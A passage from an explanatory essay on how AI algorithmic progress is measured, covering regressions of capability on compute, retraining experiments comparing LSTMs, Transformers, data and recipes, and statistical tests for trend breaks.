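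| 122 by major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically different from no progress. The groups may truly differ, but the same pattern would be expected if the regression had trouble separating the effects of compute and software, since a smaller estimated benefit of compute goes with a larger estimate of software progress. Even for the full set of models, the whole 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, so it is not a steady yearly rate. The 809 models also provide less information than 809 independent models would, because most are fine-tuned versions of 211 base models and have the same recorded compute as their base model.

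The conclusion that compute dominates at the frontier depends partly on uncertain compute estimates. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the logit of the score rose by 2.5. The regression attributes a rise of 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta, partly offset by a fall of 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. But GPT-4.5's compute is an outsider's estimate. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would drop to 2.1. When Mertens and colleagues left out models with such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute still accounted for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8.

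### The gap between experiments and history

Controlled experiments can check for selection bias because they vary data or compute while keeping the method fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments gave a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from historical models. Since the growth rate of data efficiency is β_year/β, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the historical study may overstate that growth rate about ninefold. Anson Ho called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay for Epoch AI.

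But selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The ninefold figure uses a corrected β but an unchanged β_year. In Whitfill's derivation, a bias in one always comes with an opposite bias in the other. The simulation results imply that training sets in the data grew about 2.6-fold a year. With a true β of 0.37, that growth alone would have cut loss by about 30% a year in the simplified formula. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a fall of only about 7% a year from data and better methods combined. Selection could account for the difference only if methods had become much worse over the decade.

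Ho and colleagues had already given another explanation, the scale of the models they studied. Their exponents are close to those in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which predicts much the same slope as Hoffmann and colleagues' law between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. The two laws diverge outside this range, but many of the historical models fall within it. The data are therefore weak evidence about which exponents are right.

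The two exponents also measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues' β applies only to the part of the loss above E, but Ho and colleagues set E to zero, so their exponent has to describe the whole loss. For a model with a billion parameters and ten billion training tokens, which is near the middle of the historical range of compute, the corrected Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of 2.63, of which E is 1.82. Adding 1% more data lowers the total loss by about 0.06%, even though β is 0.37. Ho and colleagues' exponents barely changed when they fitted E, but that check is weak evidence because the fitted E was unrealistically low.

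Whitfill acknowledges that the experimental and historical results could differ for many reasons other than selection. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the bias, though the argument that a bias can exist does not depend on it. Whitfill also notes that the problem affects almost every estimate based on historical models. Anson Ho still believes that software progress is at least several-fold a year, partly because different methods lead to that conclusion. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a bias. Whitfill proposes running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, and studying events that change developers' compute without affecting their methods.

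### Trends that match by chance

Two quantities that both rise over time will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose two unrelated series each rise by one unit a year, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. After ten years, the correlation between them will typically be about 0.97, and a regression of one on the other will explain about 94% of its variation. This is called spurious regression. A chart of frontier capability against compute would show a close fit even if compute had no effect, and so would a chart of capability against the number of AI researchers or electric car sales.

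Including the date in the regression removes a common straight-line trend, but not every shared movement. In some series, each value equals the last one plus a random step. Two unrelated series of this kind can both stay above their trend lines for years, and a standard significance test wrongly treats each year as independent evidence that they are linked. Frontier capability probably behaves partly like this, because each leading model builds on the methods of earlier ones. A regression using yearly changes is safer, since it tests whether capability grew faster in years when compute grew faster. But this only works if compute growth varies, and frontier compute has grown too steadily, over too few years, for the test to be very informative.

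Efficiency has risen steadily over time, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it may have risen with compute rather than with the date. Compute in notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year.

A good fit cannot settle such questions. Ho and colleagues' rival formulas, for example, had similar scores. Mertens and colleagues found something similar when they let the benefit of compute change over time. The estimated benefit rose by a quarter between the first and last periods, from 0.64 to 0.80, yet the share of variation explained stayed at about 53%. The increase was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include the benefit nearly doubling.

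Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is proportional to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In their alternative, this holds only while T is larger than A. If compute stops growing, better algorithms eventually stop helping, and capability levels off at T². If T has always been larger than A, the two models fit the past equally well.

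Successful forecasts can't show which explanation is right either while the old trend continues. In the example at the start of this section, both explanations predict the same loss for next year's model if compute grows fourfold again. If compute instead stayed constant for three years, loss would fall by 3% under the first explanation and 21% under the second.

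## Retraining old and new methods side by side

Almost no large training runs have used old methods, but researchers can do such runs themselves. They choose an amount of compute, train an old method and a new one on the same data, and compare the results. This way, compute and date no longer rise together, and selection bias is less of a problem. The conclusions still depend on whether the researchers tuned both methods equally well, and on whether small training runs are a good guide to large ones.

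### Two early experiments

The most informative design tests both old and new methods with small and large amounts of computing power. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. It tested three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 and three released between 2016 and 2019, running each on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved.

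| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138, so about half of the improvement required both. Shapley values attribute 45% of the improvement to hardware and 55% to software. Historical data would contain only the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one, which is too little to calculate these shares. Fichte and colleagues suspect that part of the interaction comes from tuning newer solvers for modern machines. MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106.

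*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also relied on retraining. The best classifier from 2019 matched AlexNet with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 44 times fewer operations in total.

Training details had a large effect on the results. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold, with little effect on final accuracy. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

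### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran similar experiments on language models. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern Transformer with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose this target because it was the lowest loss that every variant could reach. The Transformer had 3.6 million parameters.

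| Newer component | What it replaced | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| The optimizer AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| The activation function SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
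| Newer learning rate schedules | Older schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together, as studies often do, overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "Retro" Transformer that combined an older activation function, position encoding, rescaling method and learning rate schedule. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer, which reads text one token at a time. The product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

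One explanation is that components work best in the designs they came from. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the original. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. Curves fitted to models of many sizes gave the figures of 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, but the product is too high by either method.

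### How the gain can grow with compute

An ablation at one model size cannot show whether the gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and rose to 29-fold at a lower target loss.

A gain like this has to be expressed as a function of compute rather than a single number. Let f(C) be the compute that the old method needs to match a new model trained with C, divided by C. (Gundlach and colleagues write the same ratio as a function of the old method's compute, which changes the formula but not the argument.) f(C) is constant for an ordinary innovation and changes with C for a scale-dependent one. If the old method stops improving at some loss, f(C) becomes infinite once the new model gets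 below that loss, because no amount of compute would let the old method match it.

Suppose that both methods follow power laws, with p as the slope for the old method and q for the new one:

old method: L = E + A_old / C^p

new method: L = E + A_new / C^q

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the slopes are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows without limit as scale increases.

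The fitted slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, with E fixed at 1.9. The exponent q/p − 1 is therefore 0.39, which means the efficiency gain rises by about 0.39% for each 1% of extra compute, and by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase. This exponent is s in the earlier equation for the growth of effective compute. The next table shows what the fitted curves imply, using the rounded constants that were published.

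| Compute used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 40 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |

The experiments cover roughly the first two rows. The Retro Transformer had a slope of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so most of the difference in slope came from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer rather than from later refinements. The choice of optimizer also had little effect on the slope.

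### Correcting the balance of parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change involved no new architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found two years later that parameters and data should grow at similar rates. Under the corrected version of their formula, the best use of the same compute is about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens.

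Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is true, used it to compute the loss of a model with Kaplan's proportions, and then calculated how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. The gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's mistake wasted so little compute in small training runs that it was hard to notice before models became large.

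The calculation uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recommendation. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach writes that older models may have been trained much less efficiently than this assumption implies.

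### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

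The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year since 2012, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large. Better data, tokenizers and untested innovations could explain some of that gap, or the extrapolation could be wrong. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the ICML 2026 conference gives an earlier total of 6,930-fold, twice the newer figure, with nearly the same share from scale-dependent changes.

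Even the gain from the "other changes" may depend partly on scale. It was measured at 1.33 in small training runs but is 2.6 here, because the modern Transformer's slope is slightly steeper than the Retro Transformer's. Over such a long extrapolation, a slope difference of 0.004 is enough to double a gain.

Small developers benefited much less. At the scale of the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues combine their 7.9-fold gain with rough estimates from other research, which are factors of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers. Multiplying these gives 76, which probably overstates the combined gain. The changes they tested and extrapolated may alone have made a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

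Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from a research organization, uses the first version of the results to examine what would have happened without compute growth. The gain is 21,400-fold at the 2025 frontier but 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, so the yearly rate depends on the period chosen. Forethought calculates a doubling time of about 13 months, while Gundlach's later post spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which implies 18 months.

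### Weak points of the extrapolation

The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2. Their training compute was around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested the extrapolation's sensitivity by changing the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's slopes by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. Their share is therefore less sensitive to the slopes than the total is, but only if the LSTM's slope is shallower over the whole range.

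Other experiments have had mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, in which Transformers also had a steeper slope than LSTMs, and a study of machine translation by Bansal and colleagues, which found little difference between pure Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. The translation study measured improvement with more data instead of more compute, so it isn't a direct contradiction.

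The LSTM's shallow slope could also be partly due to poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on training large LSTMs. They tried to make the comparison fair by choosing learning rates separately for each architecture and testing a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size. They also tried dropout, the older practice of randomly switching off parts of the network during training, but it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. However, they did not search all the settings again at each size. The LSTM could also learn from connections across only 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the Transformer, which may have held it back. Tuning also mattered for stochastic gradient descent, which performed very poorly with large batches of text. With smaller batches and other recommended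 settings, AdamW's advantage over it shrank to 1.67.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with a modernized LSTM, which reached a lower training loss for the same compute. This suggests that reading text one token at a time is not what made the old LSTM scale badly. Improving the LSTM might have achieved some of the gain credited to the Transformer. The result doesn't refute the historical comparison, since nobody had this design in 2017.

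Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale. They treat the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. Counting operations also misses part of the Transformer's advantage. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to go through them in order, which leaves much of a modern chip idle and makes training slower than the FLOP count suggests.

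The experiments also did not vary the training data or cover post-training or anything invented after 2023. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and one of the researchers replied that these fell outside the period they were studying. Forethought thinks the gains from post-training probably also depend on scale, partly because small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but it knows of no study that measures those gains as a function of compute.

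### The choice of reference model

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changed nothing else, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not grow at all, because the calculation assumes that this gain stays twofold as the models get larger.

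Both rates are valid. The LSTM comparison shows how much more compute today's models would need if nobody had invented the Transformer. The Transformer comparison shows whether anyone has found something better since. The 63% becomes misleading when a forecaster treats it as the rate at which researchers will produce new methods. The essay on LLM progress makes this criticism of the roughly eight-month halving time in Ho and colleagues' study, which it describes as "milking ever more advantage from the one-time LSTM-to-Transformer switch."

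A claim about efficiency needs to include both the reference method and the amount of compute, as in "the Transformer is 40 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁷ FLOP." The claim that "algorithms became 3,000 times as efficient" is incomplete because it includes neither. The same problem affects the historical estimates from the earlier sections, most of which average over models of very different sizes.

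### Other retraining experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several innovations in GPT-2-style models at two sizes. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The efficiency gain was the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
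|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention runs the same calculation faster but saves hardly any operations. The last two changes simplify attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three rows as independent of compute because the gains exceed 1 at both sizes. They classify the last two as dependent on compute because these changes hurt the small model but affect the larger one little or not at all.

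The figures support this division only weakly. The combined gain in the third row fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not strictly independent of scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a slope, and 50,000 steps is about a twelfth of a full training run, so the results may mostly reflect early learning. One result also conflicts with the study's definition of gain. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542, which should give a gain above 1 instead of 0.96.

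Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues found that the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. For the small model, multiplying the separate gains gives 3.65, close to the measured 3.48. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 from published translation results, not from their own experiments. The upper figure compares one Transformer with a group of older models working together, which makes the older method appear to need more compute.

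The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers another test. Contributors try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR attributed a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques taken directly from existing research, 3.0-fold to adapted techniques and only 1.6-fold to new inventions, so much of the gain came from applying what researchers already knew. The total speedup equals 6.5-fold a year over the competition's 22 months. Gundlach instead measures from GPT-2's release in 2019, because the starting program imitated that model, and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

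Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, so it can serve as a measure of training efficiency. The scaling experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP also give a rate of about 1.6-fold a year, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because the experimental figure includes the switch from LSTMs, which happened before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun techniques work only in small models, but also thinks the experiments likely missed some innovations.

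In a larger test, the speedrun's techniques helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters about as much as the small one, and slightly less if anything. This fits the finding that most innovations since the Transformer bring similar gains at every scale, but it doesn't test the LSTM's slope, on which most of the 3,360-fold estimate depends. No larger replication of the LSTM comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. A single H100 could complete a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousand times larger than the ones behind the estimate, in about three days at the speed typical for Transformers, so arithmetic alone is not the obstacle. But LSTMs would run much more slowly, and tuning them properly would take many such runs.

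## Separating better data from better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure the contribution of better data. Historical fits do include that contribution, but under another name. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, D is the size of a dataset, and nothing represents its quality. Suppose that better methods make each token more useful at a yearly rate g_method, and that better text does so at a rate g_quality. Effective data is then:

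D_eff = D × e^((g_method + g_quality) × (Y − Y₀))

Only the sum of the two rates affects the predicted loss, so adding more models to the database would not separate them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot show whether developers needed less text because the text was better or because their methods made better use of it.

### A crossed experiment

Researchers can separate the gains from better data and better models by training old and new methods on both old and new data, always with the same compute. Beren Millidge proposed this test in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, using a dataset and a model recipe (the network design, optimizer and training settings) from 2022 and from 2025. Millidge expected the datasets to account for most of the gain.

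The scores in this example are invented.

| | Old data | New data | Gain from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40 | 49 | 9 |
| New recipe | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Gain from new recipe | 3 | 5 | |

On average, new data adds 10 points and the new recipe adds 4, accounting for the full 14-point improvement. The interaction is 2 points, because the new recipe adds 5 points with new data but only 3 with old data. As with the SAT solvers, historical records contain mostly the two cases where both factors are old or both are new, which here scored 40 and 54.

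To convert points into efficiency gains, researchers need to know how scores rise with compute. If ten times more compute adds 10 points for every combination of data and recipe, the new data's 10-point gain is equivalent to 10 times more compute, and the new recipe's 4-point gain is equivalent to 10^(4/10), or about 2.5, times more. If some combinations improve faster with compute than others, these factors depend on the amount of compute, and researchers have to train each combination at several compute budgets.

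### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, ran a larger version of this experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

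Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer and could read 2,048 tokens at a time. Patel and Han measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

Patel and Han could not use loss to compare models trained on different datasets, because any fixed test text favors the datasets most like it. Testing each model on unseen text from its own dataset doesn't work either, because some text is easier to predict. Millidge notes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that good models often have a lower loss on hard mathematics than on a stranger's blog, which may be full of odd word choices and unfamiliar names. A dataset of textbooks could therefore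 produce a lower loss without producing a more capable model. Patel and Han did use loss to choose the size of each model, since that only required comparing models trained on the same dataset.

The table shows the results at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The intervals cover one standard deviation in each direction. The six-year figure for both changes together follows from the yearly rate.

| Change | Efficiency gain per year | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
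|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Better recipes | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold efficiency gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from models and report that data contributed 3.24 times as much. But efficiency gains multiply, so comparing their logarithms is fairer. On that scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much as models.

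The two gains also overlap. If they were independent, they would multiply to 44, about three times the joint gain that Patel and Han measured. If Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 combination, better data contributes more than better models in either order, accounting for 92% of the joint gain when counted first and 52% when counted second. The average is 72%.

Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted this formula:

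score = average + recipe effect + dataset effect

The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a large data effect can account for most of the variation and make an interaction look negligible even when it greatly affects the value of a recipe. In the invented example, the same kind of formula explains 99% of the variation, although the new recipe gains two thirds more with new data than with old. Patel and Han also trained each combination only once for this test, so interactions can't be separated from noise in the remaining 12%.

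### The choice of recipes, datasets and tests

Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about recipes to exceed their error bars because they did only limited tuning. They mainly tuned the learning rate, which they estimated for most recipes from a few trial runs. OLMo-2, the newest recipe, came with published settings for small models, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-NeoX, one of the middle recipes, beat GPT-2 at the four smaller budgets but lost to it at the largest, possibly because the benchmark scores are noisy.

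The 3.7 figure may also be too low for the best methods available. The NanoGPT speedrun also started from GPT-2's methods and produced a 31-fold speedup without any change in data. Its contestants were optimizing a single small training run for loss, while the developers of OLMo-2 wanted a recipe that would also work for much larger models. On the other hand, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from better methods since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, which is close to Patel and Han's rate. That estimate leaves out the gain from adopting a well-tuned Transformer and counts data, longer context and hardware-specific optimizations separately.

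The data gain depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that combines 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han's benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English, so a model may not benefit from much of what it learns from patents and code. The Pile could well do better than OpenWebText on a programming test. A dataset effect therefore measures how well the text suits the test, and different benchmarks could give a very different number from 12.0.

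### Would the result hold for large models?

By Gundlach and colleagues' figure, Patel and Han's largest training runs used less than a thousandth of the compute used at the 2023 frontier. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models. Useless text takes up the limited capacity a small model needs for other things, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text. Frontier developers train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, and with a heavily filtered dataset they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times.

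However, the experiment also left out the larger size of newer datasets, an advantage that grows with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply. At 10²² FLOP, the same ratio requires about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText, so the old dataset would fall further behind. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales for the same reason.

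Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives another reason to expect large data gains at scale. It argues that a model learns common patterns before rarer ones, so a model trained on raw web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns much mathematics. Extra compute still helps with mathematics, but more and more slowly, because most of it goes into predicting other things. If this is right, a dataset rich in mathematics should make scores on mathematics tests rise faster with compute, and its efficiency gain should grow with compute too. Patel and Han's argument about capacity implies that the gain should shrink instead.

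The best evidence at larger scale is a 2024 comparison of datasets by Li and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that covers compute budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Li and colleagues report a tenfold efficiency gain for their own filtered dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Substantial data gains therefore persist with up to 1,000 times more compute than Patel and Han used. The two studies used different datasets and tests, so their results can't be compared to determine whether the gain rises or falls with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also note that data may change the exponents of scaling laws, in which case no single factor would describe its benefit. Patel and Han list a larger version of their experiment as future research.

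### Methods that make large training runs possible

Small experiments are likely to undervalue model improvements. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), also by Millidge, argues that the main purpose of research on network design is to remove obstacles to larger training runs, and that lower loss at a fixed size is secondary.

One example is QK norm. In a Transformer, attention assigns each earlier token a score for its relevance. In large models, these scores can grow too large for low-precision arithmetic to handle properly, which makes training unstable. QK norm prevents this by rescaling the numbers used to calculate the scores. It hardly changes the loss of a small model, but Millidge considers it vital for stable training at scale. Patel and Han tested QK norm as part of OLMo-2, but only at sizes where it has little benefit.

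Mixtures of experts let developers add parameters without a matching rise in the computation needed to run the model. Millidge puts the largest ordinary models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixtures of experts at about 10 trillion. Other changes make long documents practical by reducing the data that chips must fetch from memory while a model generates an answer, but a measure based on training compute does not capture this benefit.

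The efficiency gain from a technique like QK norm is close to 1x (almost no benefit) in small runs and becomes infinite at the scale where training fails without it. Millidge thinks the change is more gradual in practice, because most obstacles begin as small inefficiencies that get worse with scale. Historical studies credit much of the resulting progress to compute, because compute increased. Millidge can therefore consistently hold that data explains most software progress and that new network designs were essential.

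### The case for data as the main driver

Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Millidge's 2025 essay draws on experience of training models and presents little detailed evidence. It mainly compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training method but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic text about mathematics, code and general knowledge.

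This comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also much larger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Part of Qwen3's lead may also reflect a better match with the tests. Millidge uses "high quality" to mean close to the tasks people want models to do or, more cynically, close to the benchmarks, and guesses that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people would miss that skill, but this means that some improvements in data move a model's ability from untested subjects to subjects on benchmarks, so the measured gain can be larger than the gain in general ability.

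Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case because they can produce much larger gains than filtering. Microsoft's Phi models are a good example, and Microsoft had the roughly 60-fold efficiency advantage in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Ho adds that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than innovations that need larger training runs to produce gains.

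Ho also objects that some studies try to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, yet still find very fast software progress. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for instance, excludes distilled models and is still sixfold a year. If synthetic data and distillation were the main cause, excluding them should have lowered the estimates much more. The objection is only moderately strong, since developers do not always disclose what they trained on. It also does not rule out other improvements in data, such as better filtering and better mixtures of sources, which could have benefited all the models in these studies.

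Patel and Han's results suggest that such improvements are too slow to fill the gap by themselves. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same web crawl, and better data gave a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Better recipes brought the total to only 1.57-fold, compared with about threefold in Ho and colleagues' study. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost 50. Patel and Han suggest several possible reasons for it, including innovations that work only at scale, better tokenizers and their choice of benchmarks. They also did not test synthetic data, text written by experts or new sources of text.

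Gundlach and colleagues leave only a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' total unexplained, so data may have contributed little to the gains the two studies measured. It could still have caused most of the recent improvement on benchmarks, because both studies measured loss and both end in 2023. Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, and training on synthetic mathematics problems would do little to improve a model's predictions of such text, even if it greatly helped the model solve mathematics problems.

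## Testing whether a trend has changed

The retraining experiments cover pretraining only, so they can't show what reasoning models added after 2024. The date when a trend changed is another kind of evidence. As long as every driver grows at a constant rate, capability follows a straight line, and many ways of dividing the credit among the drivers fit it equally well. If capability then speeds up, some driver probably sped up too or began to matter more, and a driver whose growth and importance stayed the same is a poor explanation for the change. This reasoning works only if the change is real and its date is known to within a few months.

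### A line with a break

The usual method is a two-segment regression:

y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T) + noise

Here y is capability, t is the date and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before T and changes by d each year after it, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it. For any given T, this is an ordinary regression. To find T, a researcher tries every plausible date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE), the total of the squared distances between the points and the line.

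A broken line never fits the existing data worse than a straight one, because setting d to zero turns it back into a straight line. Random scatter will nearly always make some nonzero value of d fit better, and searching for the break date adds many more chances of a good fit by luck. In the textbook case of a shift in the average of a long series, the test statistic must exceed about 4 for a break to be significant at the 5% level if the researcher fixed the date in advance, and about 9 if the researcher picked the best date from the middle 70% of the series.

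Information criteria correct for this by penalizing every extra constant. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + k × ln(n)

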